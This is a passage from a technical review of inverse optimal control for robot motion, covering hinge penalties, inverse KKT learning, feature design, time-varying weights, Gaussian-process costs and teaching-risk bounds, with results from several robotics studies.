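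A known theorem, used by Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, helps explain why 0.6 is also the smallest hinge weight that kept the cup at 30 cm. Any solution of the constrained problem also solves the hinge version if the weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier. The smoothed penalty has no such threshold. In the same example, it gives a clearance of 15 cm with a weight of 0.6 and only 27 cm with a weight of 6.

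A demonstration that passes at exactly 30 cm is therefore consistent with the person either following a rule or having a strong preference. If someone moves the laptop and leaves a gap with only 25 cm of clearance, the constraint rules out any path through it, whereas a hinge allows the arm through with a penalty.

The penalty for collisions can also be too low. MoveIt's *Using CHOMP Planner*, a software guide, warns that a path through a thin obstacle may have a lower cost than a long path around it. Avaei and colleagues found that a strong preference for staying close to an object could lead to a brief collision. Raising the collision weight helped only up to a point, after which it interfered with the other preferences.

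According to the survey *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), some planners treat personal space as a hard boundary and others as a term in the cost. It seems sensible to forbid physical contact with a constraint and treat discomfort as a cost, since people accept some discomfort when there is no other way past.

### Inverse KKT learning

If the demonstrator was obeying constraints, the learner has to take them into account. Otherwise it will attribute their effects to the weights. Englert, Vien and Toussaint, in *Inverse KKT*, do this with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution of a constrained problem normally has to satisfy. The main condition generalises the balance in the laptop example:

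Σ_k w_k ∇Φ_k(τ*) + Σ_j λ_j ∇g_j(τ*) = 0

The first sum is the direction in which the weighted cost rises fastest at the demonstration. The second sum is the effect of the constraints g_j, weighted by the multipliers λ_j, which balances the first. Constraints that the demonstration doesn't touch have a multiplier of zero.

Inverse KKT learning inserts the demonstrated trajectory into this condition and solves for the weights:

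1. For any given weights, find the multipliers that bring the left-hand side as close to zero as possible. There is a formula for these.
2. Substitute them back in. The squared size of what remains is a quadratic function of the weights.
3. Minimise this function, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, which rules out setting them all to zero.

The algorithm is fast because it never has to plan a movement. In a simulated task where a robot hand slides a box across a table, it took 49 seconds to fit 537 parameters. A method that planned a new movement for each guess took nearly two hours and had a larger error.

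A demonstration provides evidence about the weights only in directions that the constraint leaves free. In the laptop example, any weight on effort satisfies the condition, because the multiplier can grow to match it.

Englert and colleagues use inequality constraints for collisions and equality constraints for contact. A cost would not be enough for contact, since a low cost can still leave a gap between the hand and a door handle. A PR2, a two-armed research robot, learned from two demonstrations to open a door from new starting positions and to new angles. Two more demonstrations, on two of a cabinet's four drawers, were enough for it to close all four.

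One way to choose equality constraints is to look for features that have the same value in every demonstration. This is risky when there are only a few demonstrations. If someone happens to carry a cup at the same height in two demonstrations, and those are the only two, the rule would make that height a constraint even though the match was a coincidence.

The method is also very sensitive to noise. In a simulated reaching task, it failed when the noise added to the demonstrations had a standard deviation above 0.00002. According to Rickenbach and colleagues, one cause of such failures is that a noisy recording almost never lies exactly on the constraint boundary, so the algorithm treats the constraint as inactive and sets its multiplier to zero.

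One solution is to replace the constraint with a hinge and average the hinge over the likely noise. This rounds off the hinge's corner by an amount that depends on the noise level. The method was tested on three simulated systems with limits on the control input and 5% noise. The true weights were between 3 and 10.

| Average error in the weights | Standard inverse KKT | Averaged hinge |
|---|---|---|
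| Mass on a spring | 4.34 | 0.48 |
| Pendulum | 8.60 | 0.86 |
| Steered vehicle | 373 | 0.25 |

A simpler fix that treats any violated constraint as active did slightly better on the mass on a spring, with an error of 0.39, but failed on the pendulum, with an error of 8.50.

These methods assume that the designer knows the constraints and that only the weights are unknown. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) instead uses the KKT conditions to recover the constraints when the cost is known. If both are unknown, a path that keeps 30 cm from the laptop could reflect either a cost for being near it or a constraint on the distance.

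### Reaching beside another person

Mainprice and colleagues used clearance features to predict how people reach when they share a workspace. Two people stood shoulder to shoulder at a table and placed coloured balls on pegs in a set order. Ten pairs did this six times each while cameras recorded their movements. The cost had three groups of features:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Distance between the two bodies | 16 distances, from one person's wrist, elbow, shoulder and pelvis to each of the same four points on the other person |
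| Smoothness | Path length and squared velocity, acceleration and jerk, for the joints and for the hand |
| Posture | Difference from a resting posture, with a separate weight for each of 12 joint angles |

They fitted the weights with path integral inverse reinforcement learning, then used the learned cost to predict new reaches. For comparison, they also made predictions with two hand-set costs. One included only squared acceleration, and the other gave squared acceleration and all 16 distances the same weight. The scores below measure the difference between predicted and actual movements, ignoring differences in timing, so lower scores are better.

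| Test | Acceleration only | Acceleration and distances | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reaches to one area, hand | 18.3 | 20.7 | 15.5 |
| Seven reaches to one area, joints | 70.1 | 77.1 | 61.7 |
| 20 reaches from three pairs, hand | 10.4 | 14.4 | 9.5 |
| 20 reaches from three pairs, joints | 40.3 | 55.3 | 46.4 |

The learned weights did best in three of these four comparisons, but the clearance features may have contributed little. Acceleration, jerk and posture had the most influence, and Mainprice and colleagues conclude that the distances between the bodies had a low impact. The hand-set costs also had no posture features, so posture could explain much of the learned weights' advantage.

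Badly weighted distances can even increase the error. In *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, an earlier version of the study with one pair of people, adding all 16 distances to a smoothness cost with equal weights raised the joint error from 40 to 81.

The distance between the two wrists had no influence. The task required people to reach into the same small area, which gave them little opportunity to keep their hands apart, so this result doesn't show that they are willing to bump hands. Some distances from the reaching person's pelvis had high weights, but these made little difference because the pelvis hardly moved.

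Mainprice and colleagues also tested the learned cost with a new partner, replacing one person with a PR2 robot and measuring distances to the robot's joints instead. Across 2,120 reaches, the weights learned from pairs of people predicted the reaches better than both hand-set costs in every round of the experiment. The predictions improved as people got used to the robot and hesitated less.

### Manipulation with binary features

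Byravan, Monfort and colleagues, in *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, divide each distance into ranges and give each range a feature that is 1 when the distance falls inside it and 0 otherwise. If the ranges are 10 cm wide, the learned weights might be 5 for the nearest, 2 for the next and 0 for the rest. They don't have to choose a single clearance radius, because the demonstrations determine where avoidance stops, to within the width of a range.

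There are about 95 features in total, according to lecture slides by Bagnell (2015), *Inverse Optimal Control*:

| Group | What the features record |
|---|---|
| Obstacles | Ranges of the smallest distance to any obstacle, and of average distances for the hand and other parts of the robot |
| Target | Ranges of the hand's distance from the target object, and its direction from the object's centre |
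| The robot itself | Ranges of the distance between its own parts |
| Elbow | Ranges of height above the table |
| Hand orientation | Ranges of tilt from vertical, and of the difference between the last two joint angles |
| Objects underneath | Whether the hand is above an electronic device, and whether it is above anything else |
| Path length | A constant that adds up along the path |

The cost jumps at the edge of each range and is flat in between, which makes it hard to optimise directly. Byravan and colleagues therefore replace the continuous space with a graph of 210,000 arm postures, each connected to its 15 nearest neighbours. The maximum entropy model can take every path on the graph into account. After learning the weights, they smooth paths from the graph with a local optimiser.

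The experiments used about 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks: approaching an object from a given side, carrying a can upright, and carrying a cup upright without passing over electronics. Training used 70% of the demonstrations, and testing used the rest. CHOMP, which had no features for these preferences, served as a measure of how hard each task was.

| Result on test scenes | People | CHOMP | Learned cost |
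|---|---|---|---|
| Approach: on the wrong side | 33% | 57% | 25% |
| Approach: in collision | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Can: average tilt | 9.4° | 13.0° | 8.6° |
| Can: in collision | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Cup: above electronics | 2.1% | 17.3% | 1.2% |
| Cup: average tilt | 7.4° | 18.2° | 5.3° |
| Cup: in collision | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.0% |

(Percentages are shares of the points along the path. In the approach task, every movement started on the wrong side.)

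The robot held the cup more upright than the people who taught it, as expected if their tilting was mostly unintended. The difference in time spent above electronics is too small to be sure of. The robot still had some collisions, because the method treats obstacle avoidance as one more preference to learn.

Most of the success seems to come from the learned cost, not from the graph paths used to start the final optimisation. When the optimiser started from random smooth paths instead, the cup was above electronics 3.1% of the time, still far below CHOMP's 17.3%. But the graph was necessary for learning. When Byravan and colleagues tried to learn the weights using only the local optimiser, the algorithm failed to converge.

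The cup task also depended on a purpose-built feature. The system identified electronic objects by comparing objects in the scene with stored models of laptops and remote controls, so it only had to learn from the demonstrations that being electronic mattered.

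## Combining features into one cost function

The range features in the cup task let the demonstrations shape the distance penalty, although the cost was still a weighted sum. Designers can also let the weights change during the movement, cover the workspace with many small features, or replace the sum with a nonlinear function. Each option leaves some choices to the designer:

| Type of cost | What the algorithm learns | What the designer still fixes |
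|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | One weight per feature | The features, including their radii and scales |
| Weights that change | A weight per feature for each phase, or a curve over time | The features, and the number of phases or type of curve |
| Grid of local functions | One weight per grid point | The variables the grid covers, its spacing and the width of each function |
| Nonlinear function of features | The shape of the function | The features, and assumptions about the function's shape |

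### Fixed weights

In their 2025 work on learning from few observations, Mehrdad and colleagues accept that a fixed weighted sum is more restrictive than a neural network, but prefer it because optimal controllers can use it directly and people can interpret the weights. A controller needs the slope of the cost, and often its curvature, at every step of the plan. With a weighted sum, it can compute these by adding up the features' slopes and curvatures using the same weights, which makes it practical to replan while the robot moves. Interpretable weights are useful in studies of human movement and for robots that work with people.

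Weighted sums are also easier to fit, because the fitting problem is convex and so any local optimum is also a global one. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds whenever the cost is linear in the unknown parameters. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) gives the same condition for a method based on the KKT conditions. The features themselves can take any nonlinear form, provided that details such as a hinge's radius are fixed in advance.

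### Scales, signs and penalties

Since weights depend on units, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises designers to scale the variables first, so that the weights express the intended trade-off. One simple method, used in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019), is to divide each feature by its mean.

Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, use a separate scale for each feature. Their planner steers two single-seat electric vehicles side by side so that the passengers can talk. The cost adds up deviations from preferred values, such as a gap of about 1.4 m between the vehicles:

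C = Σ_k (w_k / s_k) · average of |f_k − f_k*|

Here f_k is the feature, f_k* its preferred value and s_k its scale. Four of the eight terms are:

| Feature | Scale | Weight | Weight divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position in the lane | 0.203 m | 6.00 | 29.6 per metre |
| Heading relative to the lane | 0.092 rad | 3.00 | 32.6 per radian |
| Gap between the vehicles | 0.3 m | 2.00 | 6.7 per metre |
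| Acceleration | 0.2 m/s² | 1.05 | 5.3 per m/s² |

Under the scaled weights, a typical deviation in heading adds only half as much to the cost as a typical deviation in lane position, whereas the last column would suggest that heading matters slightly more.

The preferred values depend on the situation, so the same weights can describe driving both side by side and in single file past an obstacle. But the planner varied its formation less than the human drivers did. In a clear corridor, its vehicles kept a formation suitable for conversation 81–92% of the time, compared with 53–56% for the human drivers, who alternated between a close diagonal formation and a wider side-by-side one. The planner probably kept to a single formation because a penalty on deviations from one preferred formation has only one minimum.

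Morales and Ferreri also require every weight to be zero or positive. If the weight on squared torque were negative, larger torques would lower the cost, and only the motors' limits would constrain them. Rickenbach, Arcari and Zeilinger (2023) note in *Time Dependent Inverse Optimal Control using Trigonometric Basis Functions* that non-negative weights also keep the cost convex when every feature is convex, which makes planning easier. But the requirement means the designer has to know in advance whether high or low values of each feature are undesirable.

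Fitting methods often add a penalty on the weights. A penalty on the squared weights shrinks them all but rarely makes any of them exactly zero, because its slope approaches zero as the weight does. A penalty on their absolute values has the same slope, λ, at every positive weight. A feature's weight therefore stays at zero unless raising it would improve the log-likelihood by more than λ per unit. This produces a sparse cost function, in which only a few features have nonzero weights.

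Scaling also affects these penalties. If distance is measured in centimetres instead of metres, the weight on squared distance must be 10,000 times smaller to give the same cost. The penalty on that weight then almost disappears, although the preference hasn't changed.

### Learning from few observations

To fit the weights, Mehrdad and colleagues compare the demonstration with movements that the robot plans for itself:

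1. Start with small weights and plan a movement. In an early attempt, the robot may go straight through the obstacles.
2. Find a change in the weights that makes the demonstration more probable relative to the planned movements. Each planned movement counts in proportion to exp(−w·(Φ_i − Φ*)), where Φ_i is its feature vector and Φ* is the demonstration's, so movements that are already expensive have little influence.
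3. Plan a new movement with the changed weights. If its features or cost are closer to the demonstration's, accept the change. Otherwise, try a quarter of the change, and keep reducing it for up to ten attempts.
4. Add the new movement to the comparison set and repeat.

The penalties apply to the change in the weights at each iteration, so that the most important features change first.

The two older methods in the comparison, PI²-IRL and iterative scaling, begin with 20 noisy variations of the demonstration. These variations stay close to the demonstrated path, so they may never pass through an obstacle and provide an example of what to avoid. In the new method's tests, each update used only the latest planned movement.

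In the first three tests, a point moved around obstacles on a plane. The other two used a simulated seven-jointed Kuka arm with four boxes in its way. The arm's cost function had 37 features, 19 along the path and 18 at the end. Sixteen of the path features measured the distances between four of the arm's links and the four boxes.

Each score in the table is the cost of the movement planned with a learned cost function, divided by the cost of the movement planned with the true weights. Both costs are calculated with the true weights. A score of 1 is ideal. Fitting times are in brackets.

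| Test | New method | Iterative scaling | PI²-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, one obstacle | 1.01 (22 s) | 1.02 (35 s) | 3.6 (4 s) |
| Point, four obstacles | 1.19 (10 s) | 11.8, missed the target (86 s) | 12.5, missed the target (10 s) |
| Point, five obstacles | 1.13 (19 s) | 1.16 (93 s) | 12.3, missed the target (6 s) |
| Arm, original scene | 1.14 (22 s) | 1.18 (51 s) | 42, missed the target (100 s) |
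| Arm, boxes and target moved | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.08, missed the target |

The new method had the best score in every test, but iterative scaling scored nearly as well in all but one. PI²-IRL was the fastest on the point tests, although the cost functions it learned were poor.

The scores for the last test are misleading. The arm hit the boxes when it used the true weights, which Mehrdad and colleagues had tuned for the original scene. It avoided them with the new method's weights, even though that movement had twice the cost when scored with the true weights. They suggest that their small updates lead to better-balanced weights, but say this needs more investigation.

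Because the learners had the right features, these results measure only how well each method finds weights. The new method depends on its safeguards. With four obstacles, it failed completely when the check in step 3, the penalties and an extra set of shortened trajectories were all missing. When only the check or only the penalties were missing, the point reached the goal, but some of its paths hit obstacles.

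### Weights that change during the movement

Someone carrying coffee may care most about speed while crossing the room and about precision while putting the cup down. Fixed weights can't represent this change in priorities unless the features depend on the stage of the task.

In *Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues divide a movement into phases without knowing in advance when each phase begins. As in inverse KKT learning, the conditions for an optimal movement give equations that are linear in the weights, and here also in some unknown terms for the effect on the rest of the movement. The algorithm lengthens a time window until the equations have only one solution, apart from the overall scale of the weights. If the window crosses into a new phase, usually no set of weights fits, so the algorithm keeps the previous weights until the window has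 moved past the boundary.

In a simulation, a two-jointed arm moved through three one-second phases, each with different weights on the squared torques at the joints. The recovered weights were within about 0.001 of the true ones, and the estimated times of the phase changes were within about a millisecond. An older method with a fixed window could distinguish the phases but often got the weights wrong.

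Jin and colleagues then analysed 15 squats by each of six people, using joint acceleration, jerk and power as features. During a squat, nearly all the weight was on acceleration. Between squats, about 0.6 was on acceleration and 0.4 on power, while the weight on jerk was −0.01, which slightly rewards jerky movement. The features were in raw units, so the weights don't show how much each feature contributed to the cost. The method separated the two phases with an accuracy of 90–100%, compared with 68–90% for the older method.

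Rickenbach and colleagues instead make each weight a smooth curve over time:

w_k(t) = a_0 + a_1 cos(ωt) + b_1 sin(ωt) + …

The designer chooses the number of frequencies, and the algorithm learns their values and the coefficients. With one frequency, each weight needs three coefficients, however long the movement lasts. A penalty on absolute values keeps most of the weights constant. The curve also gives weights between the recorded time steps, so a controller can use it at a different sampling rate. Fitting the frequencies makes the problem nonconvex, so the algorithm tries several starting values.

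Changing weights can help a robot in new situations. *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (2020) tested learned costs on a real arm that places an object, starting from two positions. The scores are average squared distances from the target:

| Start | Default cost | Fixed weights | Separate weights for each step | Smooth curves over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
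| 1 | 27.0 | 41.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Fixed weights did worse than the default cost from one position but matched the performance of changing weights from the other. Two positions are too few to show how often changing the weights helps.

The largest test of changing weights is a 2026 analysis of the bar-touching data. Mehrdad and colleagues also fitted a single schedule of weights for all 15 people and all five postures, using only five movements per person. The average error ranged from 7.8 to 18.0 degrees, depending on the posture. They report a 27% improvement over the earlier constant weights, but their overall average doesn't match their results for the separate postures, which average 12.5 degrees, against 15.7 for the constant weights. That is an improvement of about 20%, which is still impressive because the constant weights were specific to each person.

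The schedule had a new set of seven weights for every two time steps, or 3.5 weights per step, although a recording contains only two joint angles per step. Fitting the weights to many people at once reduces the risk of overfitting, but a schedule this detailed would be risky with one or two demonstrations.

A schedule also makes preferences depend on time. Suppose the cup passes the laptop halfway through every demonstration, and the learned weight on closeness to the laptop is high only then. If someone moves the laptop to the end of the route, the weight will be low when the cup gets there. A feature for the stage of the task, such as the distance left to the table, would partly avoid this problem.

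### A grid of local functions

A designer who doesn't know the shape of the cost can cover the space with small bumps and learn a weight for each:

C(x) = Σ_i w_i exp(−β‖x − c_i‖²)

The centres c_i form a grid, and β sets the width of the bumps. With suitable weights, the sum can approximate almost any smooth cost, as long as the cost's details aren't much finer than the grid spacing. The sum is still linear in the weights, so fitting them remains a convex problem.

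The difficulty is that the number of bumps grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With five grid points per axis, a flat surface needs 5² = 25 bumps, a three-dimensional space needs 125, and the seven joint angles of the arm in the coffee task need 5⁷ = 78,125. Adding the seven joint velocities raises the total to about 6.1 billion. A few demonstrations pass near only a tiny fraction of these grid points.

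Designers therefore use grids only for a few variables they believe matter, or to adjust an existing cost. For fast battery charging, *Safe Learning-Based Optimization of Model Predictive Control* (2024) adds a sum of bumps to an overly cautious hand-written cost.

A grid fixed to the room also can't generalise when objects move. If the learned cost is high where the laptop used to be, the robot will keep avoiding that spot. To prevent this, the designer can measure positions relative to the laptop.

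### Learning from slopes and curvature

The method of Levine and Koltun works with either a weighted sum or a nonlinear cost. It looks only at the shape of the cost around each demonstration. If g is the slope of the total cost with respect to the controls and H is its curvature, the approximate log-likelihood is

log p ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det H + constant

The first term is low when the cost slopes steeply at the demonstration, because some nearby movement would then have a lower cost. The second is high when the cost rises steeply on all sides of the demonstration. Good weights therefore make the demonstration a sharp local minimum of the cost.

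In the earlier example, moving the cup d metres away from the laptop takes d² units of effort. If the laptop has a Gaussian penalty with β = 20 and the person passes at 30 cm, the slope of the effort term there is 0.6 and the slope of the Gaussian is −1.98. The weighted slopes cancel when the weight on the laptop penalty is 0.30 times the weight on effort.

For this approach, Levine and Koltun require features that are differentiable with respect to states and controls. A designer without a formula for the derivatives can estimate them by changing each input slightly, but features with jumps, such as the binary range features, are still unsuitable.

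A feature that slopes in some places can still be uninformative if the demonstration stays where it is flat. If someone passes the laptop at 40 cm and the penalty is a hinge that is zero beyond 30 cm, the penalty's slope and curvature are zero along the whole path, so its weight drops out of the formula. A method that also considers paths closer to the laptop could still learn from this demonstration.

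The local view has an advantage when people choose a poor route but follow it well. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but doesn't take the best route to the destination. In a simulated navigation task with such demonstrations, both versions of their method learned a cost that led to the right behaviour. An older maximum entropy method, which assumes that the demonstrator compares all routes, failed to learn one no matter how many examples it had.

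### Nonlinear functions of features

In a weighted sum, each feature's effect is independent of the others. Suppose the features are closeness to the laptop and how full the cup is. A weighted sum adds the same penalty for passing near the laptop whether the cup is full or empty. The designer could add the product of the two features as a third feature, or let the algorithm learn a cost function in which they interact.

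Rusu and colleagues define the cost as half the squared distance between the current feature values and a learned set of preferred values. They measure this distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the effect of changing one feature depends on the others. They tested the cost on the paths of 26 visitors to a museum gallery, with the floor divided into 30 cm squares. The features were the visitor's distances to 13 exhibits and two position coordinates. The hyperbolic cost had 15 learned parameters and predicted the paths of four held-out visitors better than a neural network with 1,601 parameters. However, four visitors are very few for comparing models.

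Levine and Koltun use a more flexible function called a Gaussian process, which draws a smooth surface through a set of values. In terms of costs, it works as follows:

1. Take the feature values at points along the demonstrations, f¹ to fⁿ, and give each point an unknown cost, y_1 to y_n.
2. Define the similarity of any two points as k(a, b) = h · exp(−½ Σ_k λ_k (a_k − b_k)²). A large λ_k means that small changes in feature k matter, while zero means that the feature has no effect. (They add a small noise term between different points.)
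3. Put the similarities between all pairs of points into a matrix K. The cost at a new point f is then k(f)·K⁻¹y, where k(f) lists its similarities to the demonstrated points.
4. Adjust y, h and every λ_k to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, using the slope and curvature formula. Extra terms favour smooth surfaces and small values of λ_k, so that only a few features matter.

The designer can also add ordinary weighted features, such as effort.

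Suppose the only feature is distance from the laptop, and the learned costs are 2 at 20 cm and 0 at 50 cm. With h = 1 and λ = 20 per square metre, and ignoring the noise term, the cost at 35 cm is 1.1. Two metres away it is practically zero, which is reasonable. But at the laptop itself the cost is only 1.5, lower than at 20 cm, because no demonstration went that close and the surface falls back towards zero. A robot might therefore treat touching the laptop as an improvement over staying 20 cm away. A hinge doesn't have this problem, because its shape includes the assumption that closer is worse.

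### Tests on a simulated arm and in driving

In 2012, Levine and Koltun compared the two versions of their method on a simulated two-jointed arm. The true reward had a peak in the centre of the arm's workspace, four pits around it, and a penalty on squared torque. They used two sets of features, both of which included squared torque. The first set also had a grid of 25 Gaussians over the hand's position, and the second had the hand's two coordinates instead of the grid.

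The weighted sum learned the reward when given the grid, but only the Gaussian process learned it from the coordinates alone. A weighted sum of two coordinates is a tilted plane, so it can't have a peak in the middle, while the Gaussian process could fit a curved surface with the right shape. When the grid was available, however, the weighted sum needed fewer examples in the navigation task.

The grid stayed at 25 functions as the arm gained joints, because the reward depended only on the hand's position. A designer who didn't know this would have needed a grid over all the joint angles.

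They tested the Gaussian process on human demonstrations in a driving simulator with continuous steering, acceleration and braking. It learned from sixteen 13-second examples of an aggressive driver who cut off other cars, an evasive driver who went fast but kept clear of them, and a tailgater. The features were speed, distance from the lane centres, and Gaussians in front of, behind and beside the other cars. The table compares the learned driving with human drives left out of the training data. The times are those spent within two car lengths of another car.

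| Style | Driver | Average speed | Time close behind | Time close in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

(Some times are longer than a 13-second drive, so they are presumably totals over several drives or cars.)

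The three learned driving styles are easy to tell apart, and two of the average speeds match the human's almost exactly. Levine and Koltun conclude that the learned driving closely resembles the human driving, but some of the differences are in the behaviour that defines each style. The learned aggressive driver spent 25% less time just in front of other cars than the human did, and the learned evasive driver spent about 50% more time close to them. The learned tailgater was 15% slower than the human and never drove just in front of another car.

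Without figures for how much the human drives varied, it is hard to know which of these differences are meaningful. The choice of features may also explain some of them. For example, a human tailgater who gets bored and overtakes is responding to how long he has been stuck, which none of the features measures.

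## Preferences that a feature set cannot express

A cost function can fail to represent a preference because it combines the relevant measurements in the wrong way or because it lacks them. A more flexible function can correct how the measurements are combined, but it cannot make up for missing ones.

### The wrong shape

The *linear span* of a feature set consists of all cost functions that are weighted sums of those features. Suppose someone wants the cup to pass 40 cm from the laptop, near enough to reach but not so near that it might spill on the keyboard. If the only feature is the distance d, the span contains only multiples of d. The lowest-cost position is then as close as possible if the weight is positive and as far away as possible if it is negative, so no weight makes 40 cm the best distance.

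The person's cost might be (d − 0.4)², which multiplies out to d² − 0.8d + 0.16. The constant makes no difference between movements of the same duration. If the designer adds d² as a second feature, weights of 1 and −0.8 therefore reproduce the preference exactly, and the robot needs no new sensor. (A method that requires non-negative weights would need (d − 0.4)² itself as a feature.)

If a designer can't guess the right extra term, an algorithm can learn the shape of the cost function instead, as in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* by Levine, Popović and Koltun. Levine and Koltun used the same idea to learn a cost function for a simulated arm from hand coordinates alone.

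A function that can represent a preference may still fail to learn it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with a simulated robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. The robot had to land each scratch some distance from the previous one without pressing too hard. They trained a neural network, whose inputs included all the relevant measurements, on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of movements. The network predicted 93% of the test comparisons correctly, but a robot that optimised the learned reward succeeded in about 1% of attempts, compared with 97% with the true reward.

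More data and larger networks didn't solve the problem. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly recorded a successful scratch, even though the network could in principle have computed this feature from its other inputs.

### Identical features, identical cost

The argument that flexibility can't replace missing information has three premises:

1. The learned cost depends on a trajectory only through its feature values at each step.
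2. Two trajectories, A and B, have the same feature values at every step.
3. The demonstrator prefers A to B.

A function always gives the same output for the same input, so by the first two premises A and B have the same cost. Therefore, no cost function of these features can express the preference in the third premise. This holds for a weighted sum, a Gaussian process or a neural network of any size, however many demonstrations there are. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* also makes the point that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however powerful the function that combines them.

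In the coffee task, suppose the arm can pass the laptop on the left or the right along mirror-image paths. Effort, cup tilt and distance from the laptop are the same on both paths at every step. The person sits on the right, where the cup would pass 20 cm from her face, so she always guides it to the left.

If the robot has no feature for the person, both paths have the same cost, like the earlier routes in front of the laptop and behind it. The path the robot takes then depends on something irrelevant, such as the optimiser's starting guess.

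The second premise requires the features to match at every step, because two paths can have equal totals even when their features differ at individual steps. Suppose one path has a closeness of 0.2 for two steps, while the other has 0.4 and then 0. A weighted sum of the totals can't separate them, but squaring closeness at each step and adding the results gives 0.08 for the first path and 0.16 for the second. This is a problem of shape, so a nonlinear function can solve it. A cost function that takes the whole sequence as input could likewise account for the bored tailgater by calculating how long he has been stuck.

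Two paths rarely match exactly in practice. If the path on the right takes slightly less effort, a flexible function could fit the demonstrations by giving a lower cost to the effort values of the path on the left. But the function still wouldn't represent the person, so the cup would pass her face if she moved her chair to the other side.

### Where the information is lost

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2023) distinguishes between what a robot observes and the features it computes from those observations. Information can be missing at either stage. If no camera covers the chair, the robot needs another sensor. If the camera shows the person but the software calculates only the distance to the laptop, the designer can add a formula for a feature that involves the person.

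A feature can also discard part of what it measures. For example, a neural network that receives only the value of the 30 cm hinge can't distinguish between any two distances beyond 30 cm, but one that receives the distance itself can.

Bobu and colleagues judge a robot's features by how accurately a linear formula can reconstruct the person's features from them, with a penalty for each extra feature. By this standard, a robot that has the feature d but lacks d² falls short, as does a robot with no measurement of the person. If any formula were allowed, only the second robot would. They prefer a simple formula because fitting a complicated one could require a lot of data from people.

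Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested what happens when an input is missing. A robot had to avoid a laptop when it carried an open cup but not when it carried a closed one. One neural network received the positions of the robot and the objects, but not whether the cup was open. It learned the same feature for both cups, although the training data included equal numbers of examples with each. Two other networks that received this information had almost no error for the closed cup.

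### Teaching risk

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) derives a limit on how much harm missing features can do, which the identical-features argument does not provide. In its setting, the teacher's true reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner receives only some of those features, or combinations of them.

Let w* be the vector of true cost weights, scaled to length 1. A matrix A converts the full list of features into the list the learner receives. The learner cannot see a change in the features if A maps it to zero.

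The true weights split into two perpendicular parts:

w* = w_seen + w_hidden

w_hidden is the part that lies along the hidden directions. Its length is the *teaching risk*, ρ. The risk is 0 if the learner receives everything that affects the true cost and 1 if it receives nothing that does.

Suppose the robot's average features match the person's in every respect the learner can measure. Let Δ be the robot's full average feature vector minus the person's.

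1. Because the measured features match, AΔ = 0. Δ therefore lies entirely along hidden directions.
2. The difference in true cost is w*·Δ. Since w_seen is perpendicular to Δ, this equals w_hidden·Δ.
3. The size of a dot product is never more than the product of the two vectors' lengths.

Together these give the limit:

abs(w*·Δ) ≤ ρ‖Δ‖

For example, suppose the features are effort, tilt and closeness to the person, and the true weights are (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If closeness is hidden, w_hidden is (0, 0, 0.8) and the teaching risk is 0.8. If a robot matches the person's effort and tilt but has 5 more units of closeness, its true cost is 0.8 × 5 = 4 units higher than the person's.

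The limit is exact here because only one direction is hidden. If tilt were hidden too, the risk would still be 0.8, but the robot might differ by 3 units of tilt and 4 of closeness. The total difference would still be 5, but the true cost would rise by only 3.2.

If tilt were the only hidden feature, the risk would be zero, because this person doesn't care about tilt. Calculating the risk therefore requires the true weights, which the robot doesn't have. The risk also depends on units. If the designer measures closeness in units a tenth of the size, the closeness values become ten times larger and the weight on closeness ten times smaller. Rescaling the weights to length 1 then gives a risk of only 0.13, although neither the preference nor the robot's behaviour has changed. A low risk is therefore reassuring only if the hidden features can't differ by much.

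Haug and colleagues also cover approximate matches. If the learner's measured features differ from the teacher's by less than ε, the difference in true performance is less than

ε/σ + ρD

D is the largest distance between the average features of any two policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches a direction perpendicular to the hidden ones, and equals 1 if A only drops some features. With ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and D = 5, the limit is 4.1, and better imitation can reduce it only to 4.

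The best behaviour can also be a bad demonstration when the learner is missing a feature. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, in which the learner can recognise only the middle cell. The best policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells. But a learner that matches only the visits to the middle cell might go left and alternate between the two worst cells.

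A teacher who alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right earns less, but the worst the learner can then do is alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left. (Haug and colleagues' main remedy is to teach the learner additional features.)

They also tested learners on grids with 100 features, giving each learner a random matrix A. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. But many learners did well despite a high risk, so the limit often far overstates how badly a learner will do.

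### From finite states to continuous movements

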